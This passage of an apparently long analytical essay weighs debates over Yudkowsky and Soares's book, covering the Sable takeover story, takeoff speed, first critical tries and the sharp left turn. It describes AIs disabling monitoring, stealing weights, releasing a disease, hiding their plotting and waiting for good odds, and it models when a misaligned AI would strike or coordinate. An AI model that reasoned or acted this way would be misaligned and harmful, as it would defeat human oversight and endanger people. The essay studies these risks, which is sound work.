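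Thinking in these new terms, Sable decides to improve itself and disable the monitoring. It knows how Galvanic trains its models, so it arranges for that night's work to pass its desire to escape, along with instructions, to the weaker version that Galvanic sells to the public.

The takeover itself lasts months. The least closely watched copies of Sable find one another. Some steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Others steal cryptocurrency and rent computers to run a large, unmonitored copy, which coordinates the rest. Sable sabotages rival companies and influences Galvanic to keep building stronger Sables.

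At this point Sable still needs people to maintain the data centers, so it doesn't kill everyone. It also avoids becoming a superintelligence, because it isn't sure it could align its own successor. It releases a virus that causes something like a mild cold and then, a month later, an average of twelve different cancers. People give Sable enormous computing power to look for cures and deploy AI throughout the economy to make up for lost labor. Sable uses the computing power to solve its alignment problem and only then improves itself to superintelligence.

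This order of events supports Harms's claim that the story has no intelligence explosion until after the takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose a relatively slow version of the story. In the book's online supplement, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped from the start of its first chapter to its third. Yudkowsky and Soares considered this faster version entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less believable.

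Collier and Alexander object to the beginning of the Sable story. Collier describes an AI that "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. She also points out that Sable learns to change its own weights during the run to reason better, which no earlier AI in the book could do. This is AI improving AI on a small scale, well before the takeover.

Alexander calls parallel scaling a "deus ex machina". He expects many competing AIs to improve over several years, and he sees no reason for parallel scaling except to replace that future with one in which a single AI goes from safe to dangerous at a specific moment. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such an advance is likely, he writes, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have defended it. He suspects that they imagine one AI waking up too fast for anyone to notice, and says he doesn't understand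 why.

Several commenters replied to Collier that Sable's abilities were not new. One said that Sable looks for ways to solve a problem until it finds one that works, as it always had, and that real models had already rewritten tests to pass them. Another noted that when the book asks whether Sable's thoughts were unprecedented, it answers "Not really." AIs had been reasoning about how to avoid retraining since 2024. Even if progress is continuous, there has to be a first time that a plan succeeds.

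This commenter also pointed out that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, invented the method of reasoning in numbers, and that three large advances in one generation of AI are not extraordinary. OpenAI's models gained about as many between GPT-4 and GPT-5: training with external tools, practice on problems with checkable answers, and training data written by other AIs. The commenter still expected reality to be somewhat more continuous than the story.

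*The title is reasonable* makes a similar defense. Companies commonly test a model at a small scale and then run it with several times the computing power, so current practice would produce a large overnight increase.

Collier answered that studying earlier AIs should help people contain Sable, unless Sable differs from them in more than degree.

The best reply to this came from a commenter who agreed with her that Sable becomes more capable and escapes oversight at the same moment, but argued that oversight could fail without any gain in capability. If a model that has always been earnest starts using sarcasm, a monitor that can't recognize sarcasm will misread it, although the model may be no smarter than before. A company might also loosen its safeguards as a test and keep them loose because the model behaved well.

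This answers the dilemma, because a small difference between two AIs can be enough to defeat a particular safeguard. But it doesn't show that people would fail to repair the safeguard. If Sable's abilities had arrived over five versions and three years instead of in one night, Galvanic would probably have seen clumsy attempts to escape before a competent one. For the story to end the same way, there would have to be a reason why the company didn't fix the cause.

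Yudkowsky and Soares do suggest an explanation. If Galvanic had noticed the problem and stopped to find a deeper solution, another company with fewer precautions might have gone ahead. They also doubt that companies could find the cause. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, NASA engineers traced the fire to probable causes such as damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, AI companies can't trace a failure this way, so they retrain the model until the bad behavior becomes rare.

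These explanations rely on competition and poor understanding rather than on suddenness. A gradual version of Sable is therefore possible, but it would need more argument than the book's version, in which Galvanic has only one night to notice anything. AI in Context's 40-minute video retelling made Sable more like existing AIs, as *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains. This suggests that the plot doesn't depend on the particular advances Sable has in the book, though it may still need a sudden change.

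Collier also noticed a different kind of suddenness in the book, which predicts an "inevitable clash" between the deep capabilities of AIs and the shallow tricks that companies use to contain them. She took this to mean that AI defeats every safeguard beyond some threshold, and called it "basically a discontinuity story". The commenter who had disputed her account of Sable agreed that there is such a threshold. But AI could cross it without a discontinuity in the sense of a jump above past trends. An AI that improves by 1 percent a month will eventually pass a human opponent who doesn't improve, and the likely winner will change in some particular month.

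### What is "it"?

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can express an almost trivial claim or a very strong one, depending on what "it" means. At least three meanings appear in the debate:

- **A misaligned superintelligence that can take over the world.** This is Harms's definition. The thesis then says that an AI that is able to take over, and has goals that conflict with human survival, will do so. That is close to true by definition.
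- **An AI able to defeat humanity, built with methods like today's.** *The title is reasonable* uses this definition. The AI's ability to win is part of the definition, but its misalignment is not, so the thesis makes a substantive claim about how hard alignment is.
- **Any superintelligence built with methods like today's.** This is closest to the book's own statement of its thesis. The thesis then has to establish both that the AI would be misaligned and that it could win.

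Suppose that somebody does build a superintelligence with methods like today's. Write *M* for the event that it is misaligned, *C* for the event that it is capable of taking over, and *D* for doom. Ignoring other routes to doom,

P(*D*) = P(*M*) × P(*C* given *M*) × P(*D* given *M* and *C*).

Harms's definition concerns only the last factor, which could be close to 1 while the others are not. For example, someone who put the three factors at 80, 70 and 95 percent would nearly accept the thesis on Harms's definition but would put the chance of doom at about 53 percent. Even if the last factor were 1, a 95 percent chance of doom would require the first two to average about 97.5 percent.

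So an argument that starts with Harms's "it" and ends with a near-certain prediction about any superintelligence has skipped two steps. Collier accused Harms of relying on hidden assumptions of this kind. The book does argue for both steps, in its chapters on AI motives and on why people would lose. The problem arises when a defender answers an objection to one of those chapters by appealing to the definition.

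"Methods like today's" is also ambiguous. *The title is reasonable* acknowledges that the book is slightly unclear about it, and interprets it as training in which developers grow an AI but can't predict its abilities or its behavior in unusual cases.

A commenter under that post thought this narrow reading made the thesis a motte and bailey, where someone asserts a bold claim but defends a more modest one when challenged. The modest claim is that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence by scaling up present methods with our present understanding. The bold claim is that everyone will die on the present course, barring a miracle or a pause of perhaps more than fifteen years. The commenter expected AIs to do a huge amount of alignment research before superintelligence arrived, so the modest claim might never apply.

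Another commenter replied that the modest claim matters because most people don't know about the danger and would readily approve the training runs that claim describes. The post's author conceded that the wording was "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish" and clarified that the book's condition would still apply after ordinary progress at current rates.

How much alignment research earlier AIs could do depends on the length of the takeoff. The commenter who made the objection gave a rough example in which more than 100,000 AIs are capable and aligned enough to take over all safety research. They need twenty years of working time to find a way of aligning much stronger AIs, which takes six months at forty times human speed. The commenter thought there was about a 65 percent chance that AI would become dangerously more capable within those six months. But the AIs doing the research would also get smarter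 and faster, which might cut the time to less than three weeks. With this adjustment, the commenter put the chance of success at perhaps 80 percent.

These numbers are guesses, and they assume that the first AIs to do research are trustworthy. But they show why the phrase "methods like today's" can't settle the issue. If AIs do the research, methods may change a lot in six months, while a much shorter takeoff might leave no time for that. In Lawfare, Kraus lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not conclusively settle.

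### Is there only one try?

The dispute is therefore about point 5. A commenter on Harms's post argued that a sudden, local takeoff seems essential to doom because, without one, there would be no single "it" to align. Companies would release imperfect AIs, see how they fail and fix the next ones. The commenter compared this to genetic engineering. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually surpass everyone else and gradually acquire more wealth and authority, but there would be no day on which somebody built "the superhuman".

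*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes a related objection to the book's analogies. Yudkowsky and Soares write about spacecraft and nuclear reactors that failed but not about the many that worked. They also compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. These comparisons make sense if there is one threshold beyond which failure is final, and the essay argues that people's experience with AI so far shows no sign of one. But that experience is weak evidence, because people still on the lower rungs would not have seen an explosion either.

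Another commenter answered that the argument is about the **first critical try**, meaning the first time an AI capable of taking over has the chance to do so, when people could not undo a failure of alignment. There can be only one fatal failure, because people would no longer be in control and could not try again. The AI could be weaker than a superintelligence, and it could be one of thousands.

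As the commenter pointed out, a critic can deny that a critical try will ever happen, because people and other AIs will always be able to contain a failure. Or the critic can accept that it will happen but expect earlier AIs and better institutions to have made success on the first attempt realistic. A sudden jump would undermine both responses, which is why Collier thinks the book needs one. Harms thinks it doesn't, because even smooth progress could reach a point where failure is irreversible.

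## Can danger arrive suddenly when capability grows gradually?

Danger can arrive suddenly even if capability grows gradually, because trying to take over would be a decision, and a decision can change suddenly while the facts behind it change slowly. In the scenario Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well only while it expects to lose a conflict with its developers. Its chances of winning could improve a little every month for years with no visible effect, until it expects to succeed and acts.

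In his 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky used concealment to illustrate how gradual progress could bring sudden danger. In his example, the first AI that can act without its programmers noticing anything might arrive only two hours after one that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean. The two are nearly equal in ability, but only the later one strikes, because the earlier one doesn't want to get caught.

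A few days later, Yudkowsky gave better than even odds that an AI would realize it could gain from taking over before it realized that it should hide this. Its plotting would be visible until it learned to conceal it. He predicted that when the signs vanished, the developers would congratulate themselves on their latest training method. After that, even with a 90 percent chance of victory, the AI would wait for 99 percent and then 99.9999, since it would lose almost nothing by a short delay. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that copies itself onto the internet early because it expects its developers to erase it and replace it with something it couldn't bargain with.

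Yudkowsky's own version of the argument probably includes a warning before the disaster. The disaster follows because the people who see the warning misread it, and the claim that they will misread it is a prediction about developers more than about AI.

Harms raised a different possibility in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. An AI that clearly can't take over might not think about doing so, because such thoughts wouldn't help it get what it wants. The first AI to put serious effort into scheming could then also be the first dangerous one, and weaker AIs would have no hidden plans for inspectors to find. Harms thought it was hard to say whether this would happen.

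In 2025 Yudkowsky told a story about a dragon to make his case to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who works on keeping untrusted AIs under control. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post about reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes Shlegeris's reply. As he understood the story, everything in it happens gradually, but there is still a "crucial phase change" between the problems people face when AIs can't take over and the problems they face when AIs can.

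Shlegeris accepted the gradual premise for the sake of argument and asked what people would have seen beforehand. If people could have found the strong AI's strange behavior in weaker AIs by looking harder, gradual progress gives them a chance to study it. Yudkowsky therefore also has to claim that some crucial phenomena would not appear in weaker AIs at all. Shlegeris also complained that the people arguing with him kept switching between "X is true" and "X would be true even if AI improved gradually", when he had mostly been discussing the second. According to the forum post, the dragon story assumes what it was supposed to justify.

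That verdict seems too harsh. The waiting argument is right that weaker AIs wouldn't show an attempt. But that doesn't mean their willingness to make one would be invisible too. On Yudkowsky's account, weaker AIs already have this willingness, and a good enough inspection could find it. On Harms's alternative, it might not exist yet.

### A toy model of waiting

Some invented numbers help to show what the argument assumes. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI, a failed one is worth 0, and continued compliance is worth 0.7. If an attempt would succeed with probability *p*, its average value to the AI is

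*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The AI therefore makes an attempt only if *p* is above 70 percent. Suppose also that *p* is 5 percent for the first generation of AI and rises by 5 points with each new generation. It reaches 70 percent in generation 14, when the AI has no preference either way. The developers see 14 generations of good behavior, and then generation 15 makes an attempt with a 75 percent chance of succeeding.

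During those 14 generations, the AI behaves exactly as a loyal one would, so the developers can't tell from its record of obedience whether it is loyal.

The outcome is very different if some of the AIs value compliance at only 0.2. They make their first attempt in generation 5, when the chance of success is 25 percent. Three in four such attempts fail, and the developers then have a warning ten generations before a patient AI would have acted. (The other one in four succeeds, so impatient AIs are a mixed blessing.)

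The value of compliance can also depend on whether the AI will get another opportunity. Suppose that compliance is worth nothing in itself and only allows the AI to try later. In each generation there is a probability *r* that the developers replace the AI with one that has different aims, which is as bad for it as failure. It should then wait as long as

(1 − *r*) × (*p* + 0.05) > *p*.

The table gives the first attempt under each set of assumptions, along with a case in which the AI misjudges its chances.

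| Assumption | First attempt | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance is worth 0.7 | Generation 15 | 75% |
| Compliance is worth 0.2 to some AIs | Generation 5 | 25% |
| Compliance is worth 0.7, but the AI overestimates its chance by 30 points | Generation 9 | 45% |
| The AI can try later, with a 6% risk of replacement per generation | Generation 16 | 80% |
| The AI can try later, with a 15% risk of replacement per generation | Generation 6 | 30% |

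How long an AI is willing to wait before trying to take over makes the largest difference here. The AI Yudkowsky describes waits to raise its odds of success from, say, 99% to 99.9%, because it loses almost nothing by waiting. An AI that expects the next round of training to change its aims may prefer a poor chance now to no chance later, though it can leave the attempt to its successors if it expects them to share its aims.

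The AI must also judge its chances accurately. If many AIs make independent estimates that are right on average, the first to act will still tend to be one that was too optimistic, so random errors produce early attempts that fail. The AI must also recognize staged opportunities. If developers could convince a patient AI in generation 5 that it had a 75 percent chance, it would give itself away at little risk to them. According to a commenter under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, pessimists don't count on this because they expect the ability to take over to be hard to fake, so behavior in a fake environment isn't reliable evidence.

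Similar motives matter because a single AI that acts too early can reveal the danger from those still waiting. Collier notes that even the proponents of *AI 2027* expect people to have chances to catch competing AIs in the act. In effect, they expect at least one AI to act before it is likely to win. That seems more likely if there are many separately trained AIs than if nearly all are copies of the same model. For the warning to help, people would also have to recognize that the failed attempt is evidence about the AIs that did nothing.

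If no AI can succeed alone, the AIs also have to coordinate. Suppose a plan needs ten separately trained AIs, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of joining. All ten would then join only about 35 percent of the time. An AI that declines might also report the others.

Gradual progress alone doesn't imply an attack without warning. An attack would come without warning if the AIs were patient, good at judging their chances of success, similar in their motives and, where they needed one another, able to coordinate. A very capable AI would probably judge its chances well, but the case for patience and similar motives is weaker because both depend on how companies train and replace their models.

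### What makes a try critical?

In his best-known statement about the first critical try, from 2022, Yudkowsky gives examples of AIs at a dangerous level of intelligence. One is smart enough to design a microscopic machine, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. He doesn't say how long it will take to reach that level, and he grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first.

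Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined the idea in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He points out that critical tries are common and usually harmless. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one, since the drinker could not learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned, but the water is almost certainly fine. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough. Having only one try is therefore worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith thinks much of the concern comes from a separate claim, that safer practice can't teach people enough about AI.

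He dates the first critical try to the point when people start relying on what an AI *chooses* to do. An AI with bad motives would fail to take over before that point but would succeed if it tried afterwards, so from then on its motives are all that prevents a disaster. People may not know when they have reached this point, and passing it doesn't make them safe, because the next, more powerful AI is another critical try.

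Harms's comparison with an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for a second attempt came up again in 2026, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One reader argued that an asteroid is a time limit, not a critical try, because people may have time for two missions, one or none, depending on how early they see it coming. Launching a superintelligence, by contrast, may itself prevent further attempts. A closer comparison would be a shield near Earth that nobody can test until the asteroid arrives.

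This distinction matters for a slow takeoff because extra years can allow more attempts against an asteroid, but only more time to prepare for the shield's single test. Harms's conclusion still holds after this correction, but his example makes it look as if there is only one attempt because time is short.

Another reader tried to define one-shot problems as a matter of degree. A try is more one-shot the more likely failure is to be fatal and the more the try differs from all the earlier ones combined. Suppose people deflect an asteroid they saw ten years in advance, and then have only six months to deflect another of the same size. The second might be a new one-shot problem, because they have to do the same work far faster. By this definition, a short takeoff can make a try more critical even if the AI is no stronger.

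A third reader noted that attackers and defenders in war both get only one try, and that one side often wins. Both sides also get only one try in the toy model, where the AI waits because it can't recover from a failed attempt. Having only one try explains why a failure would be final, but people need other evidence to estimate how likely it is.

### One AI or many?

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AIs would have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity:

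- **Unilateral:** one AI could take over without help from other AIs.
- **Coordination:** a group of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to do so.
- **Short-term correlation:** people would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power at around the same time, even without coordinating.
- **Long-term correlation:** people would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power at some point over a longer period.

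He counts copies of a model as one AI if they are working toward the same outcome. A thousand copies with a shared goal could therefore have a unilateral advantage, but two companies' AIs that happened to have similar goals would still have to coordinate.

Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any single AI from ever having a unilateral advantage, and should try. This would require everyone else to stay strong enough to stop any one AI, which is harder if that AI can gain power very quickly or starts far ahead. But the defense would probably rely on other AIs. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent security system, and supervising an AI whose behavior people can't understand may take another AI that can. If all of those AIs changed sides, they might be able to win.

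He doesn't think this is inevitable. Some of the defense could come from software that doesn't pursue goals of its own, or from tools that people can check for themselves. People could also deny AIs any unmonitored way to communicate. He considers this a promising defense against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but doubts it would hold against much stronger ones.

Cutting off communication between AIs also wouldn't stop them from seeking power at around the same time. A war or a natural disaster could give many of them a good opportunity at once. One AI's attempt could lead others to join, either because they hope to share in the victory or because they expect its exposure to make their own position worse.

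In the toy model, suppose hundreds of AIs are each waiting until their chance of success passes 70 percent, and a crisis raises every AI's chance by 10 points. Those that were between 60 and 70 percent now have a reason to act at once. The danger has arrived suddenly even though no AI has become more capable, so a forecast based only on capability would have missed it.

The time between one AI's attempt and the next also matters. If two AIs escape from their developers six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes. They probably couldn't do that if the escapes were a few days apart. Carlsmith therefore thinks long-term correlation is easier to avoid than short-term correlation.

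### Is there a threshold?

Critics also doubt there is a definite line between AIs that can take over and AIs that can't. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects, in a review quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, that this implicitly assumes a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that isn't. *The title is reasonable* describes a related objection, that people can keep finding ways to make a takeover harder, and will overlook some of them if they divide AIs into those that can outthink humanity and those that can't. The post calls this "fairly interesting" and agrees that using moderately strong AIs under tight control might give people more time.

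Carlsmith concedes part of this in a footnote. An attempt succeeds with some probability, so there may be no specific moment when an AI gains a decisive advantage. There might instead be a succession of AIs, each more likely to succeed than the last.

The critics are right that ability has no threshold, but this doesn't refute the waiting argument. In the toy model, generation 15 is only 5 points ahead of generation 14, yet the AI's decision changes abruptly. A commenter on the forum post made a similar point about engineering. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost because seals in a booster had become too cold before launch to hold back hot gas, and a seal mostly either holds or fails, even if the temperature falls gradually. The post's author answered that AI *might* fail like this, but that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires such a failure to be almost certain.

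Doing without a threshold does undermine the picture of one exam that humanity either passes or fails. People might survive several attempts by AIs with poor odds and learn from each. But they would have to act on what they learned. Suppose that impatient AIs in the toy model make one attempt in each of generations 5 through 8, with chances of 25, 30, 35 and 40 percent, and that nobody fixes anything in between. The probability that all four fail is

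0.75 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.60 ≈ 0.20.

People would have lost control by generation 8 with a probability of about 80 percent, even though no single attempt was likely to succeed.

Collier argued that no level of intelligence is enough by itself, because an AI's chances also depend on what everyone else does. Suppose better security and monitoring cancel 3 of the 5 points that the AI would otherwise gain in each generation. The patient AI now waits until generation 34, when its chance is 71 percent. If defenders can cancel all 5 points, it never makes an attempt. This is the strongest form of the case against a fixed threshold, because the result depends on how fast the AI improves relative to the defenses against it. But if defenses only slow the AI down, people get more time without getting a warning. They would see 33 quiet generations instead of 14, and wouldn't know how many were left.

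Even if ability improves smoothly with computing power, a large increase between tests can skip the stage at which bad behavior is visible. Shlegeris, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), doubted that a company would suddenly run an AI like Sable on vastly more chips, since engineers would normally increase the number gradually. He added that a company as careless as he expects probably wouldn't have fared well anyway. A commenter asked what would change if the company went from 200 chips to 2,000, 20,000 and then 200,000. If the worrying behavior starts at 40,000 chips, the last step could take the company from an AI that doesn't plot to one that plots and can hide it.

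Suppose the AI learns to hide its plotting at 100,000 chips. A company that started with 20,000 chips and doubled the number each time would see the plotting at 40,000 and again at 80,000. The commenter asked how anyone could be confident that doubling is cautious enough. Nobody knows in advance how wide the visible stage will be. If the AI learned to hide its plotting at 50,000 chips instead, a company that tested it at 30,000 and then 60,000 would miss that stage.

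## Do lessons from weaker AI carry over to stronger AI?

Some lessons from weaker AI probably carry over to stronger AI, but it is hard to tell which. Developers usually judge a fix by whether the bad behavior stops, but the behavior can stop while its cause remains.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejected the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures, and he complained that Yudkowsky often switches between the two claims. Researchers can already build small-scale versions of alignment failures. They can also measure their progress in understanding a model's internal workings against standards they can't yet meet.

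Christiano thought the danger was that AI companies may not have to face the alignment problem until too late. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but an AI company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He concluded that this makes alignment vastly harder for institutions to handle, but not so much harder as a scientific problem.

He also answered Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could hide most problems by learning to look aligned. In his view, people can study that kind of deception in advance too. If they can't solve it, they will probably fail no matter what else they know, but if they can, they will be able to see the other problems, so deception doesn't make those unsolvable.

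### Insufficient or irrelevant?

Collier took Yudkowsky and Soares to believe that current alignment work is irrelevant to superintelligence. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms replied on Yudkowsky's behalf that the work is relevant but insufficient. People can spend years on a problem that is too hard for them without getting close to a solution. Harms added that gradual progress helps only if alignment work done on Monday is still relevant on Tuesday.

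Rob Bensinger of MIRI said much the same in his 2025 reply to MacAskill. He thought a slower takeoff would help only in the way that having ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold.

Bensinger also imagined a general whose army grows by one soldier a day. The army never grows suddenly, but tests of the general while he is too weak to stage a coup don't reliably predict what he will do when he could succeed. Even if the government can read his mind and catches him wondering whether a coup would work yet, it still has to fix the problem. It might train him to stop wondering, but that training would have to hold in a situation where nobody has tested it. An AI's mind would also be changing as its power grew.

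MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that the work would be insufficient. He included work that people might do with help from AIs of roughly human ability, and in time gained by controlling misaligned AIs or making deals with them. This is a serious problem for anyone nearly certain of doom. More work wouldn't help if present work were irrelevant, but if it is only insufficient, the outcome depends on how much people will learn and how much they need to know, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

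In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms says that his pessimism, like Yudkowsky and Soares's, comes from many years of looking hard for solutions and not finding any. Christiano had already questioned this kind of evidence. He wrote that society had put very little total effort into alignment and that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI had failed to find a formula for *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, but Christiano didn't think this was much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable. He thought alignment might well be very hard, but that people mostly didn't know how hard it is.

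A small group's failure is better evidence against easy solutions than against solutions that need a large research field or experiments on AIs that didn't exist at the time. It supports serious worry, but it doesn't justify Yudkowsky and Soares's level of confidence.

Harms, whose main research areas include corrigibility, also conceded in *Max Harms's Shortform* that an AI with imperfect corrigibility probably wouldn't act against people at every opportunity. He still doesn't expect training to produce AIs that are close to corrigible by default, but if it did, he thinks slow, careful iteration could make them fully corrigible. So he and the gradualists disagree partly about how corrigible AIs will be before that iteration begins, which matters because an AI that mostly accepts correction gives its developers more chances to correct it.

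### Two routes to the forecast

Shlegeris, in his review of the book, was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But the forecast that everyone *will* die needs a further premise, and he described two that would do:

- **The world will be much the same.** Superintelligence might come very soon, or the AIs before it might have little effect on the world.
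- **The differences won't matter.** Superintelligence might arrive decades from now, after years of experience with powerful AIs, but people would still fail.

Shlegeris himself argued from the "much the same" premise until about 2020, when he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that the differences won't matter, but offer almost no defense of it in their book.

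He rejects that claim. He imagines that just before superintelligence, AIs will already be much more powerful than those of 2025, and researchers will be much more used to seeing AIs do things that nobody intended, with noticeably bad results. He thinks this period offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most of the effort should go into using them.

On his analysis, a short takeoff, or a very early one, would explain why people hadn't learned enough. Without either, Yudkowsky and Soares need some other reason to expect that people won't learn enough, even with years of practice on AIs that are nearly as strong. The possible reasons are that the AIs can't help, that people can't check the AIs' work, or that alignment stops working when AIs become capable enough.

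### Can each generation help align the next?

MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, when AI goes from roughly human ability to strong superintelligence. In his review, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes, he says people should ask whether humans can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether humans and that AI together can align the next one, and so on, rather than whether humans can align a strong superintelligence. This period would provide huge amounts of AI labor for alignment research and give people a much better idea of what the first superintelligences will be like.

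Christiano expected AIs to help with research in small ways well before they could double its pace. They could suggest ideas, find flaws in those ideas and propose changes. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up work on alignment. So even if AI began to improve itself, alignment research would accelerate too. He granted that this doesn't solve the problem, because if humans can't align AI, it isn't obvious why AIs could.

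Kraus summarizes several objections from Yudkowsky and Soares. They agree that AIs could help researchers see what is happening inside other AIs, but say that seeing a problem isn't the same as fixing it. They think an AI able to find a solution by itself would be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. They also say that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right.

Bensinger expects humans and weaker AIs to make basically no progress on alignment if companies race ahead. He thinks researchers today mostly patch one misbehavior after another until the warning signs stop, without understanding the causes. Developing a deeper understanding would take a lot of intelligence, and he thinks an AI that isn't smart enough to notice that its own preferences conflict with human flourishing probably isn't smart enough to do this work. He also asked the optimists what result would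 convince them that AI help wasn't working, and whether it would come early enough for governments to respond.

Christiano answered the objection about checking when he wrote that in almost every field, it is much easier to verify a result than to produce it. This seems right for many parts of alignment research. If an AI invents a tool for detecting deception, people can train some models to deceive and see whether the tool catches them. His claim is less convincing for the most important question, whether a method will still work on an AI that could take over, because no safe experiment reproduces that situation exactly.

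The objection about trust also applies most strongly to an AI that solves the whole problem alone. Thousands of weaker AIs could each do a small part of the work while people or other AIs checked it. Kraus finds it hard to rule out near-future AIs that are capable enough to produce useful insights and aligned enough not to murder anyone.

A simple model shows how much depends on the checks. Suppose that training produces a misaligned AI with probability *f*, and that tests catch a misaligned AI with probability *d* but never reject an aligned one. Developers keep making new versions until one passes. The probability that the version that passes is misaligned is

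*f*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *fd*).

If *f* is 20 percent and *d* is 90 percent, the chance of accepting a misaligned AI in any one generation is about 2.4 percent, and the chance of getting through ten generations without accepting one is about 78 percent. If the tests catch only half of the misaligned AIs in the last three generations, perhaps because those AIs are better at recognizing tests, the chance of getting through all ten falls to about 59 percent.

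These figures are the same whether the ten generations take one year or thirty. Time helps only if researchers use it to improve training or testing. If existing tests can't detect a certain kind of misalignment, repeating them for decades won't reveal it. The invented figures also assume that each new version is a fresh attempt. In practice, developers often retrain the AI that failed, which could teach it to pass the test without changing its aims. The tests would then become less reliable each time developers used them to correct a problem.

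### Soares's sharp left turn

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI people can test without risking their lives is in "a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare the stronger AI to a spacecraft that has to work near Mars after engineers tested it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they don't make clear why the two regimes should be so sharply separated. He guesses that they have in mind a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans, and says that step-by-step alignment could remain useful without such a jump.

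Soares gave a reason for the break in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He argued that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment does. To *generalize* is to keep working in situations unlike those in training. He expects a *sharp left turn* at some point, when an AI's skills will start to work in very unfamiliar areas but the good behavior that developers trained into it will not carry over.

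His main example, like MIRI's, is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire before they could reason abstractly about reproduction. When humans gained that ability, they didn't make reproduction their aim, and they invented condoms.

Soares also describes a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue the goals their operators describe, let certain characters remove them from a game, and avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft. They also answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind's researchers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one of the AIs becomes much more generally capable. It has learned not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this still works in new areas, but its training to accept being shut down doesn't.

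He thinks the difference arises because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. An AI with false beliefs about physics will do worse at almost anything that involves physics, whatever its aims. But an AI can reason well in pursuit of almost any aim, so becoming a better reasoner doesn't bring its aims closer to what its developers want. It may even move them further away, because a habit of accepting shutdown hinders most aims (instrumental convergence), and an AI that reasons better is more likely to notice this.

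None of this requires the AI to improve itself. Soares says in a footnote that he means intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees don't, rather than recursive self-improvement. He pictures capabilities leaping forward when alignment fails, but the same problem would arise for the reasons he gives even if the AI took ten years to become that general. Developers would then have more chances to see its good behavior failing in unfamiliar situations, which could help them fix the problem.

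Soares also says he doesn't consider alignment extraordinarily difficult technically. He thinks it is roughly as hard as mastering other scientific fields, which people have often done. He is pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he didn't expect most people to see the need until too late. On this account, a long takeoff could help a great deal, but only if researchers used the time to work on those parts.

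Christiano disagreed that an AI would have to learn good behavior while it is weak and then carry it across a huge gap in intelligence. Companies keep training their AIs as the AIs get smarter, and he saw no foreseeable way of building AI that would require such a big transfer. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection. He expected that breeding humans to be friendly and corrigible would probably work across the whole present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the program carefully, he thought it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

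This is a good answer to the claim that alignment must hold through one enormous jump in capability. It is less convincing if the people selecting AIs can't distinguish one that shares their aims from one that only wants their approval, because continued training would then reward both.

Byrnes examined the debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, including the opposite view that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. He traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs will act autonomously and how much people will supervise them. The analogies to breeding and natural selection differ in a similar way, since only a breeder supervises each generation. Byrnes ended up mostly pessimistic but suggested some approaches that might work.

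Soares said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify those levels in advance. He also said that good answers to moral questions wouldn't count as evidence either way. He admitted that, inconveniently, people who were skeptical in 2022 would probably stay skeptical until it was too late, because most of the early evidence he expected was already available.

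### Are models aligned, or do they only pass tests?

Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that AIs look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. Part of his reason is that training on human approval teaches an AI what its judges like. He writes that if slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery.

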